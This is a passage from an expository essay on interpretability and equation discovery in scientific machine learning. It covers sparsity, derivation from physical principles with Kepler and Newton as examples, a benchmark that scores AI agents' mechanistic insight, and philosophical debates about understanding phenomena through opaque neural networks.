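| Small cycle | 0.64 and 0.89 | 1 and 1 |
| Large cycle or chaos | 0.98 or more | 0.98 or more |

When they removed every true term from the list, no score exceeded 0.16. Yet in two of five small cycles, sparse regression predicted new data from the same cycle with an $R^2$ of 1.00, so a sparse equation can be accurate even when every term in it is wrong.

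These results support sparsity in one way. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) mentions a theorem-like result that a system's equations are in general discoverable only if the system is chaotic. Gallo and colleagues explain that this applies when the unknown equation could be any continuous function, because the system then has to visit every region. If scientists can restrict the candidates to a short list, a simple cycle may be enough. However, the list has to be right, and Gallo and colleagues used noiseless data for these comparisons.

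Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* that above a certain level of noise, no method can identify the true equation from the data alone. Close to that level, according to *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025), a varied set of equations can be about equally plausible but describe the same data in incompatible ways.

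Adding scientific knowledge can help when adding data can't. In *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call formulas that fit well but contradict scientific principles "pseudo-equations". Their algorithm increasingly penalizes candidates that break rules such as that bacteria stop growing at extreme temperatures. On a bacterial growth problem, one conventional symbolic regression program had an error of 0.37 within the range of its training data and 45 outside it, compared with about 0.001 and 0.003 for their method. Their method also used a language model to propose formulas, which may explain some of the improvement, but a similar method without the explicit rules had a larger error of 0.022 outside the range.

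### What shortness secures

Rowan and Doostan think sparsity is still worth having. Suppose someone who has never heard of advection or diffusion obtains two models of the dye, a neural network and the equation $c_t = -v\,c_x + D\,c_{xx}$. This person can interpret neither under Rowan and Doostan's own definition, which requires a link to known physics. But a later scientist could derive exactly this equation from the conservation of mass, as Newton derived Kepler's laws. A derivation is very unlikely to end in a long chain of network layers. Rowan and Doostan see much less value in sparsity for relations that nobody expects to derive, such as the stored energy of a particular material.

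They may underrate what a scientist can do before there is a derivation. Take the unfamiliar term $-\lambda_4|c_x|c$ and a single patch of the substance that fades to nothing on both sides. Adding up the loss along the channel gives

$$\lambda_4\int |c_x|\,c\,dx = \lambda_4\left(\frac{c_{\max}^2}{2}+\frac{c_{\max}^2}{2}\right) = \lambda_4\,c_{\max}^2,$$

with one half from each side of the peak. The loss depends on the highest concentration and not on the width of the patch. A chemist could test this by preparing a wide patch and a narrow one with the same peak, and subtracting the amount that the reaction term adds to each. If the losses were equal, the chemist still wouldn't know why the substance disappears, but would know much more precisely what a theory has to explain.

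## Derivation from known physical principles

Under Rowan and Doostan's definition, the chemist's equation remains uninterpretable until someone has that theory. They call a learned model interpretable if a scientist can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is "an empirical component of a model derived from basic physical principles". The model can be any length, and nobody needs to be able to follow its calculations. They suggest judging the definition by whether it directs researchers towards questions whose answers add to scientific knowledge, and they don't claim that it is the true meaning of the word.

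### A derived term and a measured one

Advection is a simple case of derivation. Let $c$ be the amount of dye per metre of channel. The current contributes $vc$ to the flux, so conservation of mass gives

$$c_t = -(vc)_x = -v\,c_x - c\,v_x.$$

In a uniform channel the speed is the same everywhere, so the last term vanishes, leaving only $-v\,c_x$. Someone who had only fitted that term to data wouldn't know where it stops working. The derivation supplies the missing term and shows that $-v\,c_x$ alone fails where the channel narrows, because the water speeds up there and stretches the dye over a greater length.

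Diffusion also depends on Fick's law, which contains a diffusivity that someone has to measure. Rowan and Doostan point out that all scientific models have empirical parts like this, and that scientists know what these parts mean from their place in the model. Newton's gravitational constant, for instance, scales the force between two masses, although nobody has derived its value.

The empirical part can also be a whole function. Suppose someone stretches a rod, and let $W(\lambda)$ be the energy stored per unit volume where the material is $\lambda$ times its original length. The tension per unit area is the derivative $W'(\lambda)$. If $u$ is how far each point has moved, then $\lambda = 1+u_x$, and conservation of momentum gives

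$$\rho\,u_{tt} = \big(W'(1+u_x)\big)_x = W''(1+u_x)\,u_{xx},$$

where $\rho$ is the density. Conservation of momentum doesn't determine $W$, since steel and rubber store energy differently, but it does determine what $W$ is for. Whether $W$ is a short formula or a trained network, its second derivative is the stiffness, and small vibrations travel along the unstretched rod at speed $\sqrt{W''(1)/\rho}$. An engineer can tap one end of the rod and time the pulse to check this number. Rowan and Doostan's strain energy is a three-dimensional version of $W$, which is why they count it as interpretable in any mathematical form.

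### Explanation by laws and by unification

The definition has a precursor in the philosophy of science. In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the circumstances. For example, a patch of dye is 6 metres downstream because dye moves with the water, the current runs at 2 metres per minute, and someone poured the dye in three minutes ago. Scientists can explain a law in the same way, by deducing it from a more general one. Rowan and Doostan quote Hempel's phrase for this, "subsuming the uniformities under more inclusive laws", and say it fits their approach.

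From Kitcher they take the reason for wanting such deductions, which is that a few principles can then cover many phenomena. The three equations below describe quite different systems, but all follow from the rule that a conserved quantity changes in a region only by flowing across its ends:

| Conserved quantity | System | Empirical law for the flow | Resulting equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Dye in still water | $-D\,c_x$ | $c_t = D\,c_{xx}$ |
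| Energy | Heat in a metal bar | $-k\,T_x$ | $\rho C\,T_t = k\,T_{xx}$ |
| Momentum | Vibrations in a stiff rod | $-E\,u_x$ | $\rho\,u_{tt} = E\,u_{xx}$ |

Here $T$ is temperature, $k$ is the conductivity, $C$ is the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree, and $E$ is the stiffness. A student who knows the rule only has to remember what is conserved and how it flows. Rowan and Doostan compare this to data compression, with the conservation law as a short code that a scientist can expand into a different equation for each system. Even a short equation may be as isolated from the rest of science as a neural network if nobody can connect it to such a principle.

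### Kepler and Newton

Papers on equation discovery often mention Johannes Kepler as the model for what they hope to do. Rowan and Doostan use him as their main example of a short law that was not interpretable. Working from Tycho Brahe's naked-eye observations, Kepler published two laws of planetary motion in 1609 and a third in 1619:

- Each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus.
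- The line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.
- The square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its semi-major axis (half the longest diameter of the ellipse).

Kepler's third law is $T^2 = d^3$, where $T$ is a planet's period in years and $d$ is its distance from the sun in multiples of the Earth's distance. Jupiter is 5.20 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, and its period is 11.86 years, so $d^3$ is 140.6 and $T^2$ is 140.7. But Kepler did not know why his laws held, and he could not reason about them in terms of gravitational force because the modern concept did not yet exist.

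Newton derived the laws about 70 years after the third one appeared. For circular orbits, the third law takes only a few lines. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *AI Descartes*, wrote out the premises for a computer. The sun and a planet, with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$, circle their common centre of mass at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$. Since $m_1d_1 = m_2d_2$ and $d_1+d_2=d$, the planet's distance from that centre is $d_2 = m_1d/(m_1+m_2)$. Gravity must supply the force that keeps the planet on its circle at angular speed $w$:

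$$\frac{Gm_1m_2}{d^2} = m_2d_2w^2 = \frac{m_1m_2\,d\,w^2}{m_1+m_2}.$$

This gives $w^2 = G(m_1+m_2)/d^3$. The period is $T = 2\pi/w$, so

$$T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{G(m_1+m_2)}\,d^3.$$

Kepler knew only that the constant in front of $d^3$ was the same for every planet. The derivation shows that it depends almost entirely on the sun's mass. Jupiter's moons should therefore obey the same law with a different constant, from which astronomers can work out Jupiter's mass relative to the sun's. The derivation also adds a small correction for the planet's own mass. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the sun's mass, which shortens its period of nearly twelve years by about two days.

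Strictly speaking, then, nobody can derive Kepler's third law from Newton's theory, because the theory contradicts it. The definition has to allow for approximate derivations, and Cornelio and colleagues show how to measure them. Their program fits formulas to data by symbolic regression and tries to prove each one from the premises. If a formula $f$ fails, the program calculates how far it can be from the derivable function $f_B$:

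$$\beta = \max_{x\in S}\frac{|f(x)-f_B(x)|}{|f_B(x)|}.$$

$S$ is the smallest range of conditions that contains all the data, so $\beta$ also covers cases between the measured ones. None of the formulas the program fitted to planetary periods was exactly derivable, though some came close. So a computer can test whether a formula is derivable and how close it comes, at least when someone has supplied premises that are complete and consistent.

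*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023) quotes the remark that Kepler's third law, not an apple, led Newton to gravitation. A planet on a circle of radius $r$ accelerates towards the centre at $4\pi^2r/T^2$. If $T^2 = kr^3$, this equals $4\pi^2/(kr^2)$, which is an inverse-square law. Deriving Kepler's law from gravitation would have explained little if Kepler's law had been the only evidence for gravitation. But gravitation also covered other things, including the moon's orbit. The moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so its acceleration should be $9.8/60^2$, or about 0.0027 metres per second squared, and its distance and period give the same figure. A "basic" principle therefore has to be more than a premise that someone adopted to get the result, so the definition needs Kitcher's idea as well as Hempel's.

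The calculation with $kr^3$ also shows why a short law helps later theorists. If Kepler had left a trained network instead of a formula, Newton could have compared its predictions with those of his theory, but he could not have substituted the network into the formula for acceleration and derived the inverse-square law.

### Consequences of the definition

Rowan and Doostan accept that the basic principles cannot be interpreted, since scientists have nothing deeper to derive them from. Newton worried that critics would dismiss force as metaphysical and avoided claims about what it really was. Christiaan Huygens found gravitational attraction "absurd", and Leibniz tried to make sense of it with a fluid-like aether. Scientists today are used to force and energy, and Rowan and Doostan say this familiarity takes the place of interpretation.

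Which principles count as basic depends on the field. Engineers can treat thermodynamics as basic, whereas statistical physicists derive it from the behaviour of molecules. Everyone can treat Newton's mechanics as basic for events on Earth, although it follows from general relativity. Fields can also differ over the empirical parts of a model. A statistical physicist might regard the strain energy of rubber as an unexplained fit, because in principle it follows from the molecular structure. So the same model may be interpretable to engineers but not to physicists. Rowan and Doostan don't see this as a problem, and they suggest taking the conservation of mass, momentum and energy as basic for most scientific machine learning.

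The most awkward consequence of this definition is that a new law is uninterpretable until someone derives it from known principles. A new basic principle stays uninterpretable unless someone finds a deeper one to derive it from. Rowan and Doostan conclude that interpretable equation discovery is limited to what the historian Thomas Kuhn called "normal science", or work on narrow technical problems within accepted principles.

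### Can a new principle be interpretable?

One might object that requiring derivation from known principles excludes the discoveries people want most from counting as interpretable. Rowan and Doostan can answer that an uninterpretable law may still be valuable, as Kepler's laws were when Newton tested his theory against them. A more ambitious answer is that an algorithm could find the missing principle along with the law.

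Srivastava, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI Noether*, have built a program for this. It takes a set of premises and a law that doesn't follow from them, all written as polynomial equations. It finds the set of values that satisfy the premises and the law together, and splits this set into its simplest pieces, much as the solutions of $xy=0$ split into $x=0$ and $y=0$. It then tests whether adding the equation of one piece to the premises would make the law derivable. Srivastava and colleagues report that the program can explain Kepler's third law even when important premises are missing. The algebra above shows how this could work for gravity. Without the formula for gravitational force $F$, but with Kepler's law in its corrected form, the remaining premises give

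$$F = m_2d_2w^2 = \frac{m_1m_2\,d}{m_1+m_2}\cdot\frac{G(m_1+m_2)}{d^3} = \frac{Gm_1m_2}{d^2}.$$

The extra premise needed to derive a law isn't always unique. In one small example, the known premise is $x^2 = ay^2$ and the law is $b^2x^2 = az^2$. The law follows if $z = by$, $z = -by$, or $a = 0$. A scientist has to choose among these, and would probably reject $a = 0$ if $a$ were the mass of a pendulum.

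The premises may also be wrong rather than incomplete. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (2023) describes a test in which a program received the correct premises for Kepler's third law plus a false formula, and used data to screen out the false formula. This matters for the definition because deriving a model from a false principle does not make the model better.

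A harder problem is that an algorithm can propose a formula for gravitational force only if someone has already put force on the list of variables, and Kepler had no such variable. In *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, Xia and Zhang (2026) used symbolic regression to rederive the law of gravitation in stages from data on planets, exoplanets and double stars. For the solar system, their method found $F = m\,(4\pi^2/T^2)\,R$ for a planet of mass $m$ at distance $R$, and also Kepler's third law. For the double stars and exoplanets, it found by itself that the useful mass is $mM/(m+M)$, where $M$ is the mass of the other body. It then combined the formulas into the law of gravitation. But Xia and Zhang had calculated $F$ from Newton's second law before the search began, and they acknowledge that deeper concepts, such as the nature of interactions, remain out of reach.

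*Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (2026) argues more generally that the core of an equation includes the assumptions behind its variables, and that equation discovery usually takes those variables as given. The objection is therefore strongest for new concepts. If a new law relates existing concepts, an algorithm may be able to find a missing premise, and the law can become interpretable once independent evidence supports that premise.

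### A network in a known place

The second half of the definition may be too generous, since it lets in any opaque network whose role is known. Consider a network that stands for the flux of the dye:

$$c_t = -\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,\mathcal N(c,\,c_x;\,\theta).$$

The flux has a known role in the conservation of mass, so this network is interpretable under a literal reading of the definition. Rowan and Doostan say that a network for the whole right-hand side, $c_t = \mathcal N(c, c_x, c_{xx};\theta)$, is not interpretable without prior knowledge.

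In the model with the flux network, the total amount of dye stays the same for any choice of weights, because whatever leaves one stretch of the channel enters the next. The other model lacks this constraint and can create dye out of nothing. Still, neither network shows whether the dye drifts, spreads or does both. Rowan and Doostan say their definition equates interpretability with an understanding of mechanism, but in this case it doesn't, because someone can know what the network represents and still not know how the dye moves.

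The best defence is that scientists leave parts of a model empirical when they don't need to know how those parts work. An engineer designing a bridge needs to know how stiff the steel is but doesn't need to know why. That is a good reason to accept the strain energy, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how dye moves, because the flux network is the part of the model that should explain this. The second half of the definition therefore seems right only for parts that the scientist isn't trying to explain.

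### A flagpole and its shadow

Hempel's account faced an objection that also applies here. If the sun is at an angle $\alpha$ above the horizon, a flagpole of height $h$ casts a shadow of length

$$s = \frac{h}{\tan\alpha}.$$

When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and anyone can deduce either length from the other. But only the pole's height explains the other length. Posner and colleagues recount that critics concluded Hempel had confused deduction with explanation, and that later philosophers looked for the factors that are really responsible for an outcome.

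Suppose an algorithm learns to estimate the heights of poles from photographs of their shadows, and finds $h = s\tan\alpha$. This formula follows from geometry and the fact that light travels in straight lines, so it is interpretable under Rowan and Doostan's definition. But it doesn't explain why a pole is as tall as it is.

They could reply that they were defining interpretability, not explanation, but this would be weak because they want an interpretation to answer a scientist's "why". A better definition would require the derivation to run from causes to effects. Many of the equations they care about already meet this requirement, because the present concentration determines the flux, and the flux determines how the concentration changes next. Rowan moves in this direction in the 2026 paper, using a definition by the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, in which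 a mechanism consists of entities and activities that together produce regular changes. For the dye, Rowan takes the density as the entity and the flux as the activity. A definition that required causes to produce their effects in this way would exclude the formula for heights, because shadows don't produce flagpoles.

### Does a model need the right form to extrapolate?

In the same paper, Rowan argues that a learned model extrapolates only if it has the right mathematical form. Machine-learning researchers usually test a model on new cases that resemble the training data, but Rowan wants a stricter test because scientists expect more of their equations. An engineer who looks up the stiffness of steel, for example, doesn't need to know how far the laboratory stretched its sample. Rowan considers a model to generalize if its error stays below a chosen tolerance for inputs outside the training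 region but within a larger region that the scientist cares about.

The argument goes like this:

1. The data must single out one set of parameters (or sets that all give the same predictions). Otherwise, models that fit equally well will disagree about new conditions. Rowan trained ten neural networks from different random starting points on the same noiseless data. They agreed inside the training region and tended to diverge outside it.
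2. This isn't enough, because the best parameters may belong to the wrong kind of formula. If the truth is $y=x^2$ and the data cover $x$ from 0 to 1, the best straight line is $y = x-\tfrac16$. It is unique and never off by more than $\tfrac16$ in that range, but at $x=3$ it gives 2.83 instead of 9.
3. So the model must also have the same form as the process that produced the data, meaning that some choice of parameters would reproduce the process exactly.

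Rowan illustrates this with the steady Allen–Cahn equation, a standard model of how a mixture separates into two phases:

$$\kappa\nabla^2u + \sigma u(1-u^2) + f = 0.$$

Here $u$ describes the local state of the mixture and is zero at the boundary, and $f$ is the input. The term with $\kappa$ smooths out differences, and the term with $\sigma$ pushes the mixture towards one phase or the other. Rowan simulated data from this equation and fitted the four types of model to it. To make the results easy to draw, Rowan limited the input and the output to two fixed shapes each, so every model mapped two input amplitudes to two output amplitudes.

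| Model | What the scientist supplied | Inside the training region | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted coefficients | The equation, without $\kappa$ and $\sigma$ | Accurate | Accurate |
| Sparse equation discovery | Nine candidate terms, including the true ones | Accurate | Accurate |
| Neural differential equation | The quantities the equation may depend on | Accurate | Quickly goes wrong |
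| Neural operator | No equation | Accurate | Goes wrong, but less than the neural differential equation |

Rowan concludes that extrapolation is built into a model and cannot be learned from any amount of data. In safety-critical engineering, someone would therefore have to guarantee that a neural operator never receives inputs outside its training region.

The example supports only part of this. The two successful methods had access to the true terms, so their success shows that the right form can be enough. Showing that the right form is necessary requires a general argument. Rowan admits to not knowing how to prove it, and says only that a model of the wrong form would need extraordinary luck.

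The last row of the table also complicates Rowan's claim. The neural differential equation is closer in form to the true process than the neural operator is, because it makes a prediction by solving an equation, yet it did worse. This doesn't contradict Rowan's claim, because both networks failed, but it suggests that a partly correct structure may not help. Rowan reports the comparison only as plots of one example, so it is hard to know how general the result is.

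Rowan rules out the neural differential equation because physical laws rarely put one nonlinear function inside another, as deep networks do. This reason doesn't always hold either. If the network's nonlinear function is $\sigma(z)=\max(z,0)$, the network can pass its inputs through every layer unchanged, since $z = \sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)$. With suitable weights, it then returns exactly $-v\,c_x + D\,c_{xx}$ for every possible input, which is the right form for the dye. But fitting the data doesn't single out those weights, because many other networks fit the same data and differ elsewhere. Rowan's first requirement therefore matters more than the paper suggests.

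Kepler's third law is a counterexample to the strict version of the claim. It leaves out the planets' masses, so no choice of its constant reproduces the true periods exactly. The most distant planet Kepler knew of was Saturn, which is about 9.5 times as far from the sun as the Earth is. Neptune is about 30 times as far as the Earth, and the law still correctly gives it a period of about 165 years. Since Rowan's test tolerates small errors, the claim should probably be that the form must remain a good approximation in the new conditions, which the training data alone cannot establish.

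This argument and the position in the 2025 paper can both be right, though they seem to clash. In the 2025 paper, Rowan and Doostan refuse to equate interpretability with generalization, citing the problem of induction, by which past success never guarantees that a model, simple or complicated, will work in new conditions. Kepler's laws worked well beyond his data although nobody could yet interpret them. Conversely, a neural network for the strain energy is interpretable by the 2025 definition, but by the 2026 argument it shouldn't be trusted for larger deformations than those it was trained on.

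The two papers use "mechanism" differently. In the 2025 paper, understanding a mechanism requires a derivation, while in the 2026 paper, a model discovers a mechanism if it has the right form and the data determine its parameters, whether or not anyone can derive it. By the 2026 paper's standard, Kepler came close to discovering a mechanism in 1619, though he had no way of knowing it.

### Scoring insight separately from the equation

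If a model can have the right form before anyone understands it, researchers need separate tests for form and understanding. *Beyond Equation Search* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ClosureBench, a benchmark meant to test the two separately. It has 60 tasks in five areas of science and engineering. In each task, an AI agent receives the main equations of a simulated system with one empirical relation hidden. The agent starts with 1,000 observations and can run up to 30 more simulations. It can choose settings such as wall temperature or inlet speed, but it can't choose the local conditions directly. It then submits an equation and a scientific report.

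One task concerns a chemical that reacts as it flows through a heated channel. The hidden relation is

$$S = -0.025\,\frac{C}{C+0.5}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{T-300}{20}\Big),$$

where $S$ is the rate at which the reaction changes the concentration $C$, and $T$ is the temperature in kelvins. At low concentrations the chemical disappears in proportion to $C$. At high concentrations the rate levels off, and every 20 degrees of warming multiplies it by about 2.7.

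The measure called Mechanism Insight is about properties like these. Researchers list the important ones beforehand, including which variables matter, how the relation changes with each of them, how they interact and what happens at the extremes. A language model then matches claims in the report to the list, and gives each match 1 point or half a point. If the points add up to $W$, the score is

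$$\frac{2W}{\text{number of claims}+\text{number of listed properties}}.$$

If a report made eight claims, fully matching three of five properties and half matching another, it would score $7/13$, or 0.54. Padding a report with extra claims lowers the score. Two of the researchers checked 150 pairs of claims and properties by hand, and the language model agreed with them on 88%.

Hu and colleagues score insight separately because two equations can be about equally accurate but imply different trends or limits, and because an agent can identify part of a mechanism without finding the whole equation. The results are for SCOPE, their own system, in which several agents pursue rival conjectures. A task counts as solved if at least 95% of the equation's test predictions are within 1% of the true value.

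| Language model | Solved in the familiar range | Solved outside it | Mechanism Insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 41.7% | 25.0% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.9% | 32.8% | 0.37 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.4% | 38.3% | 0.47 |

The system with Qwen solved the most tasks in the familiar range, but the system with Kimi had more insight and did much better outside that range. This fits the idea that understanding and extrapolation go together. However, GPT-5.4-mini also beat Qwen outside the range with no more insight than Qwen, and three systems are too few to establish a pattern. The evidence the agents collected fully supported only about two-thirds of the claims in the Kimi reports.

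Every equation the agents submit already has a known role in a derived model, so it is interpretable by Rowan and Doostan's definition whether or not it is correct. Mechanism Insight picks up differences that this definition misses, but it doesn't require a derivation. One of Hu and colleagues' examples is the conjecture that a reaction's rate levels off because a surface has a limited number of active sites. They list two formulas that fit the conjecture, $y = ax/(b+x)$ and $y = a(1-e^{-bx})$, where $x$ is the concentration and $y$ is the rate. A report based on either formula could earn credit for claiming that the rate rises and then levels off.

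A derivation can distinguish between them. Let $p$ be the fraction of sites that are occupied. In the simplest theory, which goes back to the chemist Irving Langmuir, molecules attach to free sites at a rate $k_a x(1-p)$ and leave occupied ones at a rate $k_d\,p$. When the two rates balance,

$$p = \frac{x}{x + k_d/k_a}.$$

If the reaction rate is proportional to $p$, the first formula follows and the second does not, and the fitted constant $b$ is the ratio of the two rate constants. Cornelio and colleagues' program proved a formula of this kind from Langmuir's premises. An agent could hardly do the same for some ClosureBench tasks, because language models invented or altered many of the hidden relations, which researchers then checked for physical consistency. One such relation, for the absorption of an acidic gas by falling droplets, contains the twelfth power of the temperature.

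## Understanding the model and understanding the phenomenon

ClosureBench requires agents to submit an equation, so scientists can at least read what an agent proposes. A large neural network may predict well without providing an equation. Physicists and philosophers disagree about how well scientists have to understand such a network before they can use it to understand the phenomena it predicts.

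### Structure and scientific content

Gambhir and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to understand, or approximate, a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output. Explainability, in their sense, is the ability to map that interpretation onto existing knowledge of the subject. Newton's law of gravitation would be just as interpretable with a different gravitational constant, because its form would be the same. These are their four combinations, with their examples:

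| | Explainable | Not explainable |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretable** | Newtonian gravity, general relativity | Pictures of what an image network's layers respond to |
| **Not interpretable** | None, in general | Proprietary language models; AlphaFold, with a reservation |

Interpretability without explainability is common even in ordinary physics. Astronomers often describe how the density $\rho$ of a halo of dark matter changes with the distance $r$ from its centre by a formula such as

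$$\rho(r) = \frac{\rho_s}{(r/r_s)\,(1+r/r_s)^2},$$

where $\rho_s$ and $r_s$ are fitted constants. Close to the centre, doubling the distance halves the density, and far out it divides the density by eight. Anyone can see this from the formula, but Gambhir and colleagues say that nobody can explain why simulated haloes have this particular shape. Their extreme case of an unexplainable model is a look-up table. A table of measured pendulum periods is perfectly easy to follow, but it gives no period for an angle that isn't in it.

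They leave the box for "explainable but not interpretable" empty because someone has to identify a part or a behaviour of a model before relating it to anything known. One of their test cases is a calculation in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists write many predictions of this theory as a series in the strength of the force, $\alpha_s$:

$$\sigma = \sigma_0\,(1 + c_1\alpha_s + c_2\alpha_s^2 + \dots).$$

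Each additional loop in the calculation brings another factor of $\alpha_s$. The integrals for the ten-loop coefficient $c_{10}$ are nearly impossible to do, but a physicist knows without doing them that doubling $\alpha_s$ would multiply the ten-loop term by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. This partial interpretation is enough to connect the prediction to the theory.

Their other case is a fast surrogate. Physicists can't follow its inner workings, but they can test it on noisier data or in limits where they know the answer. Gambhir and colleagues count a surrogate as explainable as long as people understand, in terms of the original physics, where it works and how it fails.

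Their claim that explainability always needs some interpretability is true, but partly by definition. They count it as interpretability if someone knows what a whole model represents or has merely tested how its outputs respond to its inputs. Even a network for the strain energy of rubber meets this definition, because an engineer knows that its output is an energy. The claim doesn't specify how much of a model's inner workings a scientist has to understand, and the surrogate suggests that it may be very little.

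### AlphaFold and the relatives of a protein

DeepMind's AlphaFold is a neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of amino acids in its chain and the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. Gambhir and colleagues list AlphaFold under "neither" because it is extremely difficult to interpret, but they add that its predictions are anchored to biochemical principles.

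The principle they describe is that parts of a protein that touch each other have correlated histories of mutation. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 12 touches a negatively charged one at position 80, and their attraction helps hold the protein together. If position 12 mutates to a negative charge, the two repel each other unless position 80 becomes positive. Related proteins will therefore tend to have opposite charges at these positions. If the two positions varied independently, each positive half the time and negative otherwise, ten proteins would all show opposite charges only once in 1,024 cases. A real calculation also has to correct for similarity inherited from shared ancestors. A biologist who sees the pattern can guess that the two positions touch, even though they are far apart along the chain.

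AlphaFold's designers built this connection into the network, which makes it at least partly explainable, so its place in the table looks wrong. Gambhir and colleagues themselves conjecture that any model with predictive value must have something explainable or partly interpretable about it. If they are right, no successful scientific model belongs in the "neither" box.

But the principle explains how a network can predict a protein's shape, not why the protein has that shape. A protein folds because of forces among its atoms and the surrounding water, and it would fold the same way even if no related proteins had survived. Contact between two positions causes their mutations to correlate, and AlphaFold uses that correlation as evidence of the contact, as a surveyor uses a shadow to calculate a flagpole's height.

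### The same idea under different names

What Gambhir and colleagues call explainability is close to what Rowan and Doostan call interpretability. Wetzel and colleagues use "interpretable machine learning" more broadly, to mean translating what a machine has learned into a language humans understand. They warn that interpreting an algorithm doesn't necessarily lead to scientific understanding.

| | Understanding how the model behaves or works | Connecting it to scientific knowledge |
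|---|---|---|
| Gambhir and colleagues | Interpretability | Explainability |
| Rowan and Doostan | Transparency (its behaviour is easy to read) | Interpretability |
| Wetzel and colleagues | Interpreting the algorithm | Gaining scientific understanding |

Wetzel and colleagues also grade types of model for interpretability on a five-point scale. Linear regression gets 5, decision trees get 4 and ordinary neural networks get 1. These grades belong in the middle column, since a linear regression on meaningless variables would still get 5. Most of the physics they review concerns the right column.

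The terms in that column aren't exact synonyms. Rowan and Doostan require a derivation, or a known place in a derived model, whereas Gambhir and colleagues accept looser connections and treat explainability as a matter of degree. The halo formula is an empirical part of larger cosmological models, so Rowan and Doostan could call it interpretable, but Gambhir and colleagues use it as an example of a failure to explain.

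### Is opacity the obstacle?

The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that scientists can understand a phenomenon with a network they don't understand well. In her view the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence that connects the model to the phenomenon. Her argument has three premises:

1. An explanation can leave out how a model carries out its steps.
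2. Only a complete black box, about which people know nothing except inputs and outputs, rules out understanding. People know more than that about neural networks.
3. Equally opaque networks provide different amounts of understanding, and the difference depends on the evidence that links them to the world.

She supports the first premise with factorials. A program can compute $4!$ by multiplying upwards, $1\times2\times3\times4$, or by working back from $4\times3!$. A climate scientist whose model needs a factorial doesn't have to know which method the computer uses.

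A richer example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin are scattered on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest free square. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin does not have to be in the majority to stay where it is. The result is the same whether someone moves the coins by hand or runs the rule on a computer.

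At first, Schelling's model showed only how segregation *could* arise from individual preferences. Years later, studies of where people choose to live provided limited evidence that such preferences are one of the causes of real segregation. The model gained explanatory power from this evidence, even though nobody had learned anything new about how the model itself worked. It would not have explained real segregation if institutional racism had turned out to be the only cause.

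For the second premise, Sullivan points out that modellers know how they trained and tested a network. They can also use saliency maps to catch gross errors, such as a network that distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

The third premise rests on a comparison of three networks. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already knew that the appearance of a mole is a good guide to melanoma, so the link is strong. Another, called Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 medical conditions. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, probably because doctors test for diabetes in routine check-ups, so knowing that a patient was tested is little help in predicting the disease. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions instead of disease, which weakens the link.

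The remaining network predicted from photographs on dating sites whether white Americans had described themselves as gay or straight. Given five pictures of each of two men, one gay and one straight, it told them apart 91% of the time. Its developers took this result as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan concludes that the network, however accurate, explains nothing about the origins of sexual orientation.

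By her argument, the strength of the link for AlphaFold depends on the question. The link is strong if a biologist asks what shape a protein has, because researchers have compared many predictions with measured structures. Freiesleben and colleagues say that AlphaFold essentially solved CASP, the field's standard prediction challenge. But if the biologist asks why the protein has that shape, there is hardly any link.

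The link for the "why" question seems harder to strengthen without studying the network. Sullivan says the evidence has to connect the causes or dependencies a model uncovers to those in the world. Anyone can read Schelling's proposed cause from his rule and then look for it in real cities. With AlphaFold, researchers first have to find out which dependencies the network has learned.

### Right for the wrong reasons

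Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, agree with Sullivan that evidence has to link a model to its target, but reject her further claim that scientists already understand networks well enough. They point out that her three cases are evidence that the link matters, which doesn't show that opacity is unimportant. Similarly, if three equally dry plants grow differently because they get different amounts of light, that doesn't show that plants don't need water.

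They also reject the comparison with factorials. A short rule gives the factorial of every whole number, but nobody has such a rule for recognizing handwritten digits. A 28-by-28 grid of black or white pixels can form $2^{784}$ images, or about $10^{236}$, and people know the right answer only for the ones they have looked at. Protein structure is similar, since a chain of just 100 amino acids, with 20 possible kinds at each position, has about $10^{130}$ possible sequences.

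Räz and Beisbart do not think that saliency maps fill the gap either, because each map applies to only one input. They cite tests in which some widely used methods produced similar maps even after researchers had randomized the network's weights.

Their main argument uses a demanding notion of understanding, on which a person understands why something happens only if they have a nearly correct explanation. A network can supply one only if its predictions rest on the features that account for the phenomenon. People who don't know why the network predicts well can't tell whether it relies on those features. The pneumonia model, for example, was accurate for most patients but would have been dangerous in use.

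Räz and Beisbart add that in 2022 researchers still didn't know in general why networks predict well on new data. In one experiment they describe, researchers randomly shuffled the labels of the training images, so that there was nothing to learn. The networks still fitted the training set well, so they must have memorized it. The same kinds of network, trained on the correct labels, do well on new images, which they couldn't do by memorizing. Existing theory couldn't explain the difference.

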